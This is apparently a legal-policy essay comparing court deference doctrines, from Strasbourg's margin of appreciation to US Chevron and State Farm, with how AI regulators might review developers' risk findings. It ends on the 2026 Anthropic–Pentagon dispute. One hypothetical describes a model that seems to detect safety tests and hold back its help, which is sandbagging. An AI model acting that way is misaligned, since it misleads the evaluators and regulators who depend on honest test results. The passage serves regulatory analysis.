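Five of the eight dissenters objected to the method itself. They wrote that a thorough debate may help the court understand why a country needs a restriction, but doesn't show that the restriction complies with the Convention and should not alter the margin. They found it very hard to accept that essentially the same ban could be unnecessary in Switzerland and necessary in Britain.

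Process-based review will always produce some results like this. A regulator using it might clear one developer's model and hold back a similar model from a rival that had tested it less carefully. That difference in treatment is defensible if careful testing makes a model more likely to be safe, or at least helps the regulator tell whether it is. It is hard to defend if both developers did the same testing and the first only kept better records.

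The campaign group also argued that British judges should not have deferred to Parliament on this subject, because Parliament consists of political parties and the parties benefited from the ban, receiving free airtime that campaign groups did not. The majority counted the free airtime in the ban's favour, as a controlled exception for the bodies most central to democracy, and did not address the parties' self-interest. But a unanimous vote is less impressive when the voters share an interest in the result. Approval by several of a developer's internal committees is also less impressive if everyone on them gains when the company releases the model.

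### The "strong reasons" rule and Protocol 15

National courts, like parliaments, can earn deference. In 2004 the Strasbourg court found that Germany had failed to protect Princess Caroline of Monaco from magazines that printed photographs of her daily life. The German courts then changed their approach. She complained again, this time with her husband, about holiday photographs that the German courts had allowed magazines to print beside articles on the illness of her father, Prince Rainier. In 2012, in Von Hannover v Germany (No 2), the Grand Chamber unanimously found no violation.

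Zysset's *A Culture of Justification or a Culture of Presumption* quotes a passage in which the Strasbourg court observed that the German judges had carefully balanced the publishers' freedom of expression against the couple's privacy, and had attached fundamental importance to whether the photographs contributed to a debate of general interest. Where national courts have balanced the two rights according to the criteria in its case law, the Strasbourg court now needs "strong reasons" to substitute its own view.

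The rule lets national courts decide how much weight to give each factor, but they cannot choose the factors themselves. These include how well known the person is, how they have behaved towards the press, what the publication contained and how the photographer took the pictures. The Strasbourg court does not defer in this way to a court that ignores them. A regulator could similarly publish the factors that a developer's risk assessment must address. It would then need strong reasons to overrule a developer that had addressed them properly.

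In a dispute between privacy and free speech, a ruling for either side restricts somebody's Convention right, which is a good reason to tolerate a range of answers. That reason does not carry over to AI regulation, however, because a developer's wish to release a model does not have the standing of a Convention right when weighed against other people's safety.

The German case also shows that a party can regain deference. Germany lost in 2004, and its courts then adopted the Strasbourg court's criteria. The Strasbourg court could see this change in their judgments, and in 2012 it accepted their conclusions.

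Meanwhile several governments were pressing the court to interfere less. After a 2012 conference in Brighton, the member states adopted Protocol 15, an amendment to the Convention, in 2013. It came into force in August 2021, once every member had ratified it. It adds a paragraph to the preamble affirming that states have the primary responsibility for securing Convention rights and "enjoy a margin of appreciation", subject to the court's supervision. Lawyers call this principle subsidiarity. The paragraph does not define how wide the margin is or what a state must do to earn it, so the court still sets the conditions in its judgments.

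*Judicial avoidance at the European Court of Human Rights* (Jackson, 2022) attributes the turn to procedure partly to this political pressure. The court depends on states to carry out its judgments, and they can threaten to leave. Political pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Hatton and Hirst came years before Brighton. But it is a reason to be careful about copying the doctrine, since large AI companies can also put pressure on their regulators. A regulator that defers because it fears a company's reaction learns nothing about whether the company's judgment is sound.

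### How much a good procedure earns

Legal scholars have disagreed about whether a good national procedure can end the court's own examination of an issue. Arnardóttir (2017), in *The "procedural turn" under the european convention on human rights and presumptions*, analysed the case law and distinguished complete deference, where the court makes no assessment of its own on a point, from partial deference, where it gives the procedure some weight but also considers the merits. She found that the court increasingly relied on the quality of national procedures but usually deferred only partially.

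She also found three lines of cases in which the court presumed that the state had complied with the Convention unless something showed otherwise. They concern national courts' findings on facts and national law, states' claims that a restriction has a legitimate aim, and the balancing of two rights, as in Von Hannover. The presumption could lead the court to defer completely on part of its assessment. Arnardóttir criticized extending it to proportionality, which she regarded as the court's central task.

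This kind of study shows how judges explain their decisions, which may differ from their actual reasons. A court that already intends to uphold a law has a reason to praise the debate that produced it. Even so, the finding fits cases such as Lindheim v Norway (2012), about a law that let householders extend the leases on their land on unchanged terms. Zysset cites it as a case where the court diverged from a national decision even though the national authorities had considered the Convention.

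The court applies this approach unevenly. Czech, Heschl and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency, Coherence and the Turn Towards Procedural Review in the European Court*, examined a sample of 30 recent cases about expelling settled migrants and concluded that the court's practice was far from consistent. The court has also often given a state credit for a good parliamentary debate, but has seldom held the lack of one against a state as it did in Hirst. A government that skips the debate therefore gives up a possible advantage but runs little risk of a penalty. A regulator that wanted developers to improve their procedures would have to count poor ones against them.

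### The Bosphorus presumption and its rebuttal

The Strasbourg court defers to the European Union's legal system as a whole. In May 1993, Irish authorities impounded an aircraft in Dublin that a Turkish company, Bosphorus Airways, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. A European Community regulation implementing United Nations sanctions against Yugoslavia required them to. The company complained that Ireland had violated its right to property. Ireland had no power to change the regulation, and the court could not review the Community directly because the Community had not joined the Convention.

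In 2005 the Grand Chamber resolved this with the presumption of equivalent protection. If an organisation such as the EU protects rights at least as well as the Convention does, the court presumes that a state has respected the Convention when it merely carries out its obligations as a member. "Equivalent" means comparable, not identical, and it covers both the rights and the mechanisms for enforcing them. The presumption does not apply where the state had any discretion. In later cases the court added that the EU's own supervision must have had a chance to work, which can require a national court to refer an open question to the EU's Court of Justice.

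An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection of their rights in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". The court ruled unanimously for Ireland, but six judges warned in a separate opinion that this standard was low compared with the court's usual supervision.

They had some reason to worry, since almost sixteen years passed before the court found the presumption rebutted. In Bivolaru and Moldovan v France (2021), Romania had used European arrest warrants to ask France to hand over two men to serve prison sentences. EU courts must execute these warrants with few exceptions, one of which is a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. Romania's own information indicated that Moldovan would have between two and three square metres of personal space in his cell. The Strasbourg court strongly presumes that less than three square metres is degrading. The French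 judges nevertheless approved his surrender, relying on general assurances about other aspects of his detention. The Strasbourg court held that they had a solid factual basis for recognising the risk, that the protection of his rights had been manifestly deficient, and that France had violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment.

The presumption did not apply to Gregorian Bivolaru's complaint. Sweden had granted him refugee status before Romania joined the EU, and France's highest court had not asked the Court of Justice how that status affected an arrest warrant, which was an open question of EU law. The Strasbourg court therefore examined the surrender for itself and found no violation. The other man had won even though the presumption applied to his case, so withdrawing deference meant only that the court looked more closely.

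The presumption was also rebutted only in Moldovan's case. The court did not declare the EU's arrest warrant system unsound, and France can rely on the presumption again when it next executes a warrant.

The presumption covers only a state with no discretion, and a developer applying its own safety framework usually has a great deal. Even if an AI regulator has approved the framework, the comparison would at most support accepting mechanical steps unless something is plainly wrong. An example of such a step is determining whether a model passed a prescribed test with a failing score set in advance. Moldovan's case also depended on a figure already in the French court's file. A regulator that sees only a developer's summary could miss an equivalent figure, such as a test result above the company's own threshold.

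### Whether a state can stage its deliberation

If holding a debate earns deference, governments have a reason to hold one just to have it on record. Speeches about human rights are easy to make, and a national court can cite Strasbourg judgments without letting them affect the result. De Londras broadly welcomes process-based review but acknowledges this danger. She told the judges that merely discussing the Convention, even at length and in detail, could not be enough, and neither could "performative engagement" with the case law.

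She answers that the court should examine the quality of the deliberation by asking whether the authorities engaged with the Convention accurately and in good faith, whether the outcome reflects real consideration of proportionality, and whether the national court explained how it handled the Strasbourg judgments. Even then, she would have the court ask whether the result itself fell within the margin. That question matters most because a well-staged procedure could satisfy the others.

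Hatton suggests also checking whether the procedure changed anything. The government ended up with a stricter scheme than it had proposed, and altered the scheme again after residents' local councils challenged it in court. A regulator could ask a developer for cases in which an evaluation delayed a release or led to an extra safeguard. Such cases would be useful evidence but not proof, since a developer that expects the question can plan a concession.

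Jackson doubts that judges can assess political debate at all. In his view, the court misunderstands such debate and judges it by legal standards. This objection applies less to a regulator reading a safety case, because a safety case is supposed to be a technical argument.

Good faith is harder to judge. De Londras would have the court return to strict scrutiny when national authorities have manifestly misapplied the Convention, when they have openly decided to breach it, or when its standards need to develop. A reviewer can usually recognise these situations by reading the decision, but it is harder to tell when a government has hidden its real reasons or a developer has left out an unfavourable test. To find that out, the reviewer needs information from someone else, such as an opposing party, a whistleblower or an independent evaluator. In Strasbourg, the applicant supplies much of this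 information, but nobody has that role by default when a developer submits its findings to a regulator.

She also warns against going easy on states with a reputation for not needing supervision. Judging each decision by the procedure behind it should prevent that, but only if the reviewer examines the procedure each time.

The analogy is also limited because the court had spent decades deciding cases on their merits before it turned to procedure. De Londras recounts that Robert Spano, a former president of the court, described the change as a move towards checking whether national authorities had properly applied principles that were "already embedded". Those earlier decisions allowed the court to tell German judges in Von Hannover (No 2) what a proper balancing exercise contained. AI regulators have nothing like that body of decisions. If they start with procedure, they will have to take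 much of their idea of a good procedure from the companies they are reviewing, at least until they have decided a fair number of cases themselves.

Even an honest and thorough procedure can fail a minority that is outvoted. Cumper and Lewis make this objection in *Uncertainty, Irony and Subsidiarity* about blanket bans, which the court has often upheld after a full national debate. When it upheld Belgium's ban on face coverings in public, it noted with approval that the decision had taken several years and involved wide debate. But Muslim women who wear the veil are a small minority, and can be outvoted however long the debate lasts. Zysset quotes Angelika Nussberger, a former judge of the court, who wrote that human rights review exists to counterbalance majority decisions and cannot do so by looking at procedure alone. Zysset argues that the state owes people a justification for the restriction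 itself, and that a presumption in the state's favour lets it avoid giving one.

Partial deference answers some of this, because the court still considers the merits. It helps less in a close case, where the credit a state receives for its procedure may decide the result. The problem is worse for AI, since many of the people a dangerous model could harm have no part in the developer's procedure. The Heathrow residents at least had access to the consultation paper and about eight months to object before the new rules took effect.

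## American courts and agency expertise, from Chevron to Loper Bright

When somebody sues a US agency, the court may have to review both how the agency reads the statute it administers and its view of the facts, including its predictions about what a product or policy will do. For forty years courts deferred on both. Since 2024 they have decided for themselves what statutes mean, but they still defer considerably to agencies on facts and predictions.

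A finding that a model is very unlikely to help anybody build a biological weapon is a prediction, so the case law on predictions is the most relevant here. Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, is better known. It also matters because a regulator can't judge whether a risk is "unreasonable" until somebody settles what the statute means by that word. The end of Chevron also shows how a court can withdraw deference from every agency at once.

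### Reading statutes: Skidmore, Chevron, Mead and Kisor

In Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in the company's fire hall. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that these views could guide judges but did not bind them, having "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Their weight would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was and whether he had been consistent.

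Only some of this is deference in the strict sense, since sound reasoning would persuade a judge whoever wrote it. Judges defer when they give an agency's view extra weight because the agency has been consistent and has long experience with the statute, a record that an outsider with an equally good argument would lack.

Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984) gave agencies much more deference. The Clean Air Act required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then install a dirty machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's interpretation using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if so it applied Congress's answer. If the statute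 was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

The court's reasons included the complexity of the scheme, the care the agency had taken and the agency's indirect accountability to voters through the president. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, gave a blunter reason during the deliberations: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A confused judge has good reason to hesitate before replacing an agency's view. Barrett and colleagues would also ask for a reason to trust that view, and confusion doesn't provide one.

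In United States v. Mead (2001), the court tied deference to formal procedure. Customs officials had issued a ruling letter classifying imported day planners as bound diaries, which carried a tariff. Customs offices issued more than 10,000 such letters a year. The court held that Chevron applied only where Congress had given an agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. In practice, Chevron mostly covered decisions made in formal hearings and rules that the agency had first published for comment. Less formal views could still receive Skidmore weight.

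Mead is easier to apply than Strasbourg's process-based review, because the judge only has to check which procedure the agency used and whether it followed the steps. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, for example by giving extra weight to a risk finding only if the developer's board had signed it and outside experts had commented on a draft.

Kisor v. Wilkie (2019) concerned whether courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted the Department of Veterans Affairs to backdate his disability benefits, and the dispute was over what the department's rule meant by "relevant" records. The court kept this deference by five votes to four, but set conditions. The rule must still be ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation, and the agency's reading must be reasonable. The reading must also be the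 agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment, so an argument that its lawyers devised for the case does not qualify. The agency also may not unfairly surprise people who relied on an earlier reading by adopting a new one.

Of these cases, Kisor is the closest analogy to a developer interpreting its own safety framework, for example by deciding what "significantly" means in Anthropic's weapons threshold. A regulator that borrowed Kisor's conditions would accept the company's reading only if the company had adopted it officially, preferably before the tests, and the question required technical knowledge.

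### Why the Supreme Court ended Chevron

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when fishing companies objected to paying for federal observers on their boats. Six justices voted to overrule *Chevron*, and three dissented.

The majority relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. The Act's section on judicial review requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". It provides for deferential review of agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, but not of their legal interpretations. The majority inferred that Congress had left legal questions to judges.

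Chevron's defenders answered that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it implicitly asks the agency to fill the gap. The majority called this a fiction, since many ambiguities are accidents. It thought a statute always has a best reading, which judges are better than agencies at finding, and it said of any other reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". It also considered the rule unworkable because judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be before they defer, exceptions had multiplied, and the Supreme Court itself had not deferred under Chevron since 2016.

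Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in Loper Bright, thought Congress would want scientists in the relevant fields to decide, for example, when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological products, or whether a squirrel population in Washington State is "distinct" if it lives apart from other squirrels but has much the same genes. How much aircraft noise is consistent with restoring the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon is a trade-off between competing interests, and she would leave it to officials who report to an elected president.

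The majority replied that the parties can explain technical matters to judges, that judges will still have the agency's view before them, and that Congress can amend the statute if it dislikes the result. This process may work tolerably for questions about squirrel populations, but it could be too slow for AI. A statute on frontier models would raise similar questions, such as when an updated model counts as a new one that needs a fresh assessment. A court might settle that question years later, after developers had stopped making the kind of model at issue.

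After Loper Bright, courts may still give an agency's reading Skidmore weight, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, or give it discretion through flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts then decide how far that discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron also stand.

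In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference because it concluded that judges had never had the authority to give it, not because agencies had performed poorly. An agency therefore cannot regain it by being more careful, the way the German courts regained deference from the European Court of Human Rights. Congress can restore something similar by delegating a question in the statute, so anyone drafting a law on frontier AI would do well to specify who defines a term such as "catastrophic risk".

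### Facts and predictions

Two decisions from June 1983 show how courts review technical judgments. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had dropped a rule requiring carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to put the belts in nearly all new cars, mostly of a type that people could easily detach, so the agency concluded that the rule might do little good. The Supreme Court held unanimously that dropping the rule was arbitrary, because the agency had not even considered requiring airbags.

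Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A court will set aside the decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It will also do so if the decision is too implausible to attribute to expertise. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

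Judges can apply much of this test without mastering the science. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies that lesson to people who hand governance tasks to AI systems, arguing that they can partly make up for not understanding the substance by demanding reasons and a full record.

In State Farm, the carmakers had chosen a safety device that people could disable, and the agency treated that choice as the limit of what the rule could achieve. A regulator would make the same mistake if it gave up on filters because users could easily bypass a developer's filter, without asking whether a stronger one was available.

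Eighteen days earlier, in Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council, the court had accepted a much bolder prediction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, although no permanent repository existed. The court upheld the assumption without dissent, reasoning that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

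The Commission had partly earned this deference by acknowledging the uncertainty, using the assumption only for a limited purpose and making cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same estimate. But nobody could check the prediction then, and more than forty years later the United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its power plants.

Predictions about frontier models seem to warrant the same treatment when the agency uses its own expertise, as the Commission did. If the agency instead takes a prediction from the company it regulates, a court that defers to the agency may in effect be deferring to the company, and possibly nobody outside the company has examined the prediction. A judge has good reason to examine such a prediction more closely, at least until the agency shows that its own staff understood it.

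In 2025 the Supreme Court showed that courts should still defer to agencies on technical judgments after the end of Chevron. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the board to report on the environmental effects first, and it produced a report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the report did not adequately cover the effects of additional drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of these reports.

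The ruling extends this deference to nearly every choice an agency makes in such a report, including how much detail to give and which alternatives to study. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), that goes beyond the earlier cases, which reserved special deference for matters such as scientific predictions. Courts must still check that the agency's choices fall within a "zone of reasonableness" and that its final decision is "reasonable and reasonably explained".

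The case should not be read too broadly, partly because NEPA requires an agency to write a report but does not forbid it from approving a harmful project. Columbia Law School suggests that ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act should apply where a flaw in the report may also breach the statute governing the decision. Courts would therefore probably review decisions more closely under a law that prohibited releasing models above some level of risk than under one that only required a risk report.

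The dispute was also easy to decide. The Board said it could not refuse a railway because of its cargo, so more analysis of drilling and refining could not have changed its decision. Three justices reached the same result without deferring. A regulator with the power to block a model because of how customers might misuse it could not make the Board's argument. The outcome also fits a long pattern in this field. In *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, Lazarus counts eighteen Supreme Court cases under NEPA, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost.

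Scholars have noticed the tension between *Seven County* and *Loper Bright*. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, sees a conflict between the Court's growing hostility to agencies and its habit of reading NEPA narrowly. Zeeh (2026), in *NEPA Declawed*, reconciles the two decisions by separating law from fact. Judges decide afresh what the statute means by a "detailed" report, but defer to the agency on the facts. This line is hard to hold in practice. Columbia Law School points out that many of the choices in such a report mix law with fact, and that at one point the *Seven County* majority seems to defer even on the extent of the Board's legal authority.

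### Whether a regulator may rely on a private company at all

These cases all concern deference to a public agency. The private nondelegation doctrine, part of American constitutional law, limits how far an agency can hand its decisions to a private party.

Two coal cases set the limits on delegating regulatory power to private parties. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. It objected that the producers were private persons whose interests were often adverse to those of the people they would regulate. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court upheld a law under which private parties made recommendations that an agency could approve, reject or change.

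The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied these precedents to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. Telecommunications carriers pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter and which was 25.2% in early 2022. The FCC bases the percentage on figures from a private non-profit company, which projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' own revenue estimates. The FCC reviews the projections, revises them if necessary and publishes the percentage. If it makes no further changes within 14 days, the percentage counts as approved.

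The court upheld the arrangement by 6 votes to 3. It found that the company gave only non-binding advice and that the FCC remained the final authority. The FCC also appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and requires it to follow FCC rules.

By contrast, no regulator appoints a frontier developer's board, and the developer profits if the regulator accepts its finding. In those respects it looks more like the coal producers of 1936. But those producers could bind other companies, whereas a developer that submits a safety case only gives the regulator evidence about its own product. The arrangement is probably constitutional as long as the regulator can reject the finding. A law that required the regulator to accept any finding the developer certified would be much more doubtful.

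This is a fairly low bar. The court stressed the FCC's power to revise the company's figures, but a regulator can have such a power and rarely use it. Under the 14-day rule, even the FCC's silence can count as a decision. Courts review separately, under State Farm, whether an agency actually thought about a finding.

### Deference to audited procedure

Caputo suggests that when agencies use AI themselves, for example to decide disability claims, courts should defer to audits the agency has passed and no longer to the expertise it claims. The agency would keep a dossier on each AI system covering its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, monitoring and changes. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency had met defined standards, the court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable.

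Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. An agency without an audit would face more sceptical review. If an update materially changed the system's results or reasoning, the agency would have to revise the dossier and give notice. Caputo suggests that units inside agencies do the audits, backed by outside bodies such as Congress's Government Accountability Office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government. A central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

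Caputo wants to avoid the time and work that ordinary procedure requires. Changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. An audit could take less work because one evaluation of a system can support many decisions. Caputo says his proposal fails if the work of auditing grows in line with the complexity of the systems.

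Caputo's argument about cost gives little support for extending the idea to developers' risk findings, which he does not propose. Under such an extension, a regulator would presume a finding reasonable if the developer had passed an audit. An agency may decide a million claims with one system, so a single audit covers all of them, but a frontier developer makes a handful of release decisions a year, each about a model that may behave differently from the last. Some tests and tools could be reused, but much of the work would have to be redone for each model.

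Caputo also expects that checking work will generally take less effort than producing it. This is often true of a calculation but less likely to be true of a claim that a model can't do something, because the auditor has to search for ways to make the model do it, and a serious search may take as long as the developer's own.

If audit costs grew with the square root of complexity, a system a hundred times as complex would cost ten times as much to audit, and a regulator might keep up. If costs grew in proportion to complexity, the regulator would need a hundred times the budget. A single outside review, such as that of Google DeepMind's scheming case, cannot show how costs grow. To find out, the same auditors would have to examine several generations of models to the same standard and record their hours.

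The quality of the standard matters even more than the cost. Anthropic ran an internal survey to support its claim about automated research, and an auditor who checked only that the survey existed and was documented would have been satisfied. METR read the questions and found the evidence inadequate. An audit of frontier risk would have to assess evidence this closely, and auditors do not yet have settled standards for doing so. Audits also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Caputo himself warns against "value laundering", in which officials hide a political choice inside a technical system.

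The most useful part of Caputo's proposal may be the threat of closer review for those who skip the audit. Carelessness would then have a predictable consequence, which it has rarely had at the European Court of Human Rights.

### A regulator sued over a borrowed finding

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for AI models, partly because courts expect clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political significance. Suppose Congress passes a statute that forbids the release of any model that poses an "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" and creates an agency to decide which models do.

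In a hypothetical case, a developer submits a finding to an agency that its new model gives beginners no significant help with biological weapons. The developer had 40 volunteers plan a harmless stand-in task, half of them with the model's help. Before the trial, it had said a 10% improvement would count as significant. The group with the model did 12% better, and the developer then raised the threshold to 15%, arguing that the trial was too small for a 12% difference to mean much. An outside evaluator writes to the agency that the model seems to detect safety tests and may have given less help than it could. The agency approves the release in a one-page order that adopts the developer's finding unchanged. A public-health group sues, and the court agrees to hear the case.

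The court would decide for itself what the statute means. "Unreasonable" is a flexible word, so the judges would probably conclude that Congress had left the agency some discretion, and they would set the limits of that discretion. The court could give the agency's own reading weight under Skidmore if the agency had explained it carefully. The company's reading would count only as far as it was persuasive.

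The group might also argue that the agency had handed its power to the company. That argument would probably fail, because the agency could have refused approval.

It would very likely win under State Farm, because the order ignored both the new threshold and the evaluator's letter, each of which is an important aspect of the problem. An agency may lawfully agree with a company on every point, so changing nothing does not settle the case against it. The agency's lawyers might argue, perhaps correctly, that 12% was within the range of chance, but the agency did not give that reason when it decided. Baltimore Gas would not help the agency much, because nothing in the order indicates that the agency made its own scientific judgment.

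Now suppose that the agency's staff had obtained the raw results, recalculated the uncertainty, explained why they accepted 15%, had the evaluator retest the model, and reached the same conclusion as the company. The court would probably uphold the approval, even if the judges would have been more cautious. It could defer more to the agency because the staff had relied less on the company's judgment.

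An audit rule would give a less certain result. If the developer had passed the audit, the group would have to overcome a presumption that the finding was reasonable. It could point to the changed threshold if the dossier recorded the change and the group could see it. Showing that the model had held back would be much harder without access to the model.

Even a clear win in court might come too late. The Surface Transportation Board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025, before anyone had started building. An AI developer could release its model on the day of the approval unless a court stopped it, and would probably have replaced the model several times before a final ruling. A lawsuit can make the agency more careful next time, but the agency's own review is probably the last outside check on a model before its release.

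## National-security deference and the Anthropic litigation

Judges defer more readily on national security than on almost anything else. Much of the evidence is secret, so a court may be unable to see it or discuss it openly. Judges must also usually assess what somebody might do, which evidence seldom settles. Constitutions also give responsibility for defence to elected leaders, who answer to voters for their mistakes.

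In 2026 two American courts reached opposite results in deciding how far such reasoning goes. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for two purposes.

### Clearances, travel bans and TikTok

The leading American case is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. He lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and a past drinking problem. The Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 3 that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the Navy had followed proper procedure, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance.

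The court described a clearance as a prediction about whether a person might give away secrets, and thought that non-expert outsiders could not sensibly decide how much of that risk to accept. It also said the power over clearances comes from the president's role as commander in chief, though Congress could provide for more review. Officials may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so they must refuse it when in doubt.

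In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Supreme Court deferred to President Donald Trump on national security and upheld, by 5 votes to 4, his restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Trump had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the United States, which suggested a motive other than security. The court considered his statements but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to security. It relied on a worldwide review of foreign governments' vetting that several agencies had carried out beforehand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the review's final report was 17 pages long, and the majority answered that a report's length was little indication of its substance.

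TikTok v. Garland (2025) concerned a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, and the government feared that China could force ByteDance to hand over their data. A unanimous court accepted this as a reasonable inference, even if China had not yet done so. ByteDance had offered safeguards, but officials doubted they could monitor its compliance.

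The government had also filed classified evidence in the TikTok case, but the justices decided without it, so they were deferring to a prediction whose basis anyone could read. They also had the judgment of both Congress and the executive, which an official acting alone cannot offer.

### Two British cases about suspected terrorists

In Rehman (2001), the Home Secretary wanted to deport Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani imam, for allegedly supporting militants in the Indian subcontinent. A specialist tribunal found the allegations unproven. The House of Lords sided with the Home Secretary, holding that he could judge the danger from the evidence as a whole and did not have to prove each past act to a high standard.

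In a postscript added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lord Hoffmann wrote that ministers have special information and expertise, and that decisions with such serious consequences also need the legitimacy of being made by people whom voters can remove. He still expected the minister to have evidence for the facts behind his opinion, and left the tribunal to decide whether a deported person would face torture.

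The Lords set a firmer limit in the Belmarsh case (2004). After the 2001 attacks, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. To allow this, Britain used Article 15 of the European Convention to suspend the right to liberty. Eight of the nine judges accepted the government's view that there was an emergency. Only Hoffmann, who had argued strongly for deference three years earlier, rejected it.

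The judges nevertheless held by 8 votes to 1 that the detention power was incompatible with the Convention. British suspects posed a similar threat, but the government had not found it necessary to detain them. Foreign suspects could also go free if they agreed to leave the country, and two did, one of them for France. Lord Bingham found it hard to reconcile letting suspects go abroad with a belief that they could do Britain serious harm. The judges needed no secret intelligence to see these inconsistencies. They deferred on the size of the threat and then checked whether the government's measures made sense if the threat was real.

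### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

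Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. A developer has real expertise on the first point, which concerns what the model can do, but no special authority on the second, which concerns what a government should be allowed to do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's limits on Claude's use came from its knowledge of its models and did not second-guess military expertise.

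On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the military. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

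Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal findings under two statutes whose differences proved important.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
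| Feared conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously adding functions to or otherwise subverting a system | Similar conduct, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Before the decision, unless security is urgently at stake |
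| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### The April refusal to suspend the exclusion

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March the California court blocked the government's actions while the case continued, though it left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion under the other statute, but the court refused on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

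The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide who was likely to win. Instead, they compared the harm each side would suffer while the case was pending. They accepted that Anthropic would lose money it could not recover, but questioned the amount because Amodei had publicly said that most customers would be unaffected. They saw no sign that the company had stopped speaking out, so they treated its free-speech claim as mainly financial too.

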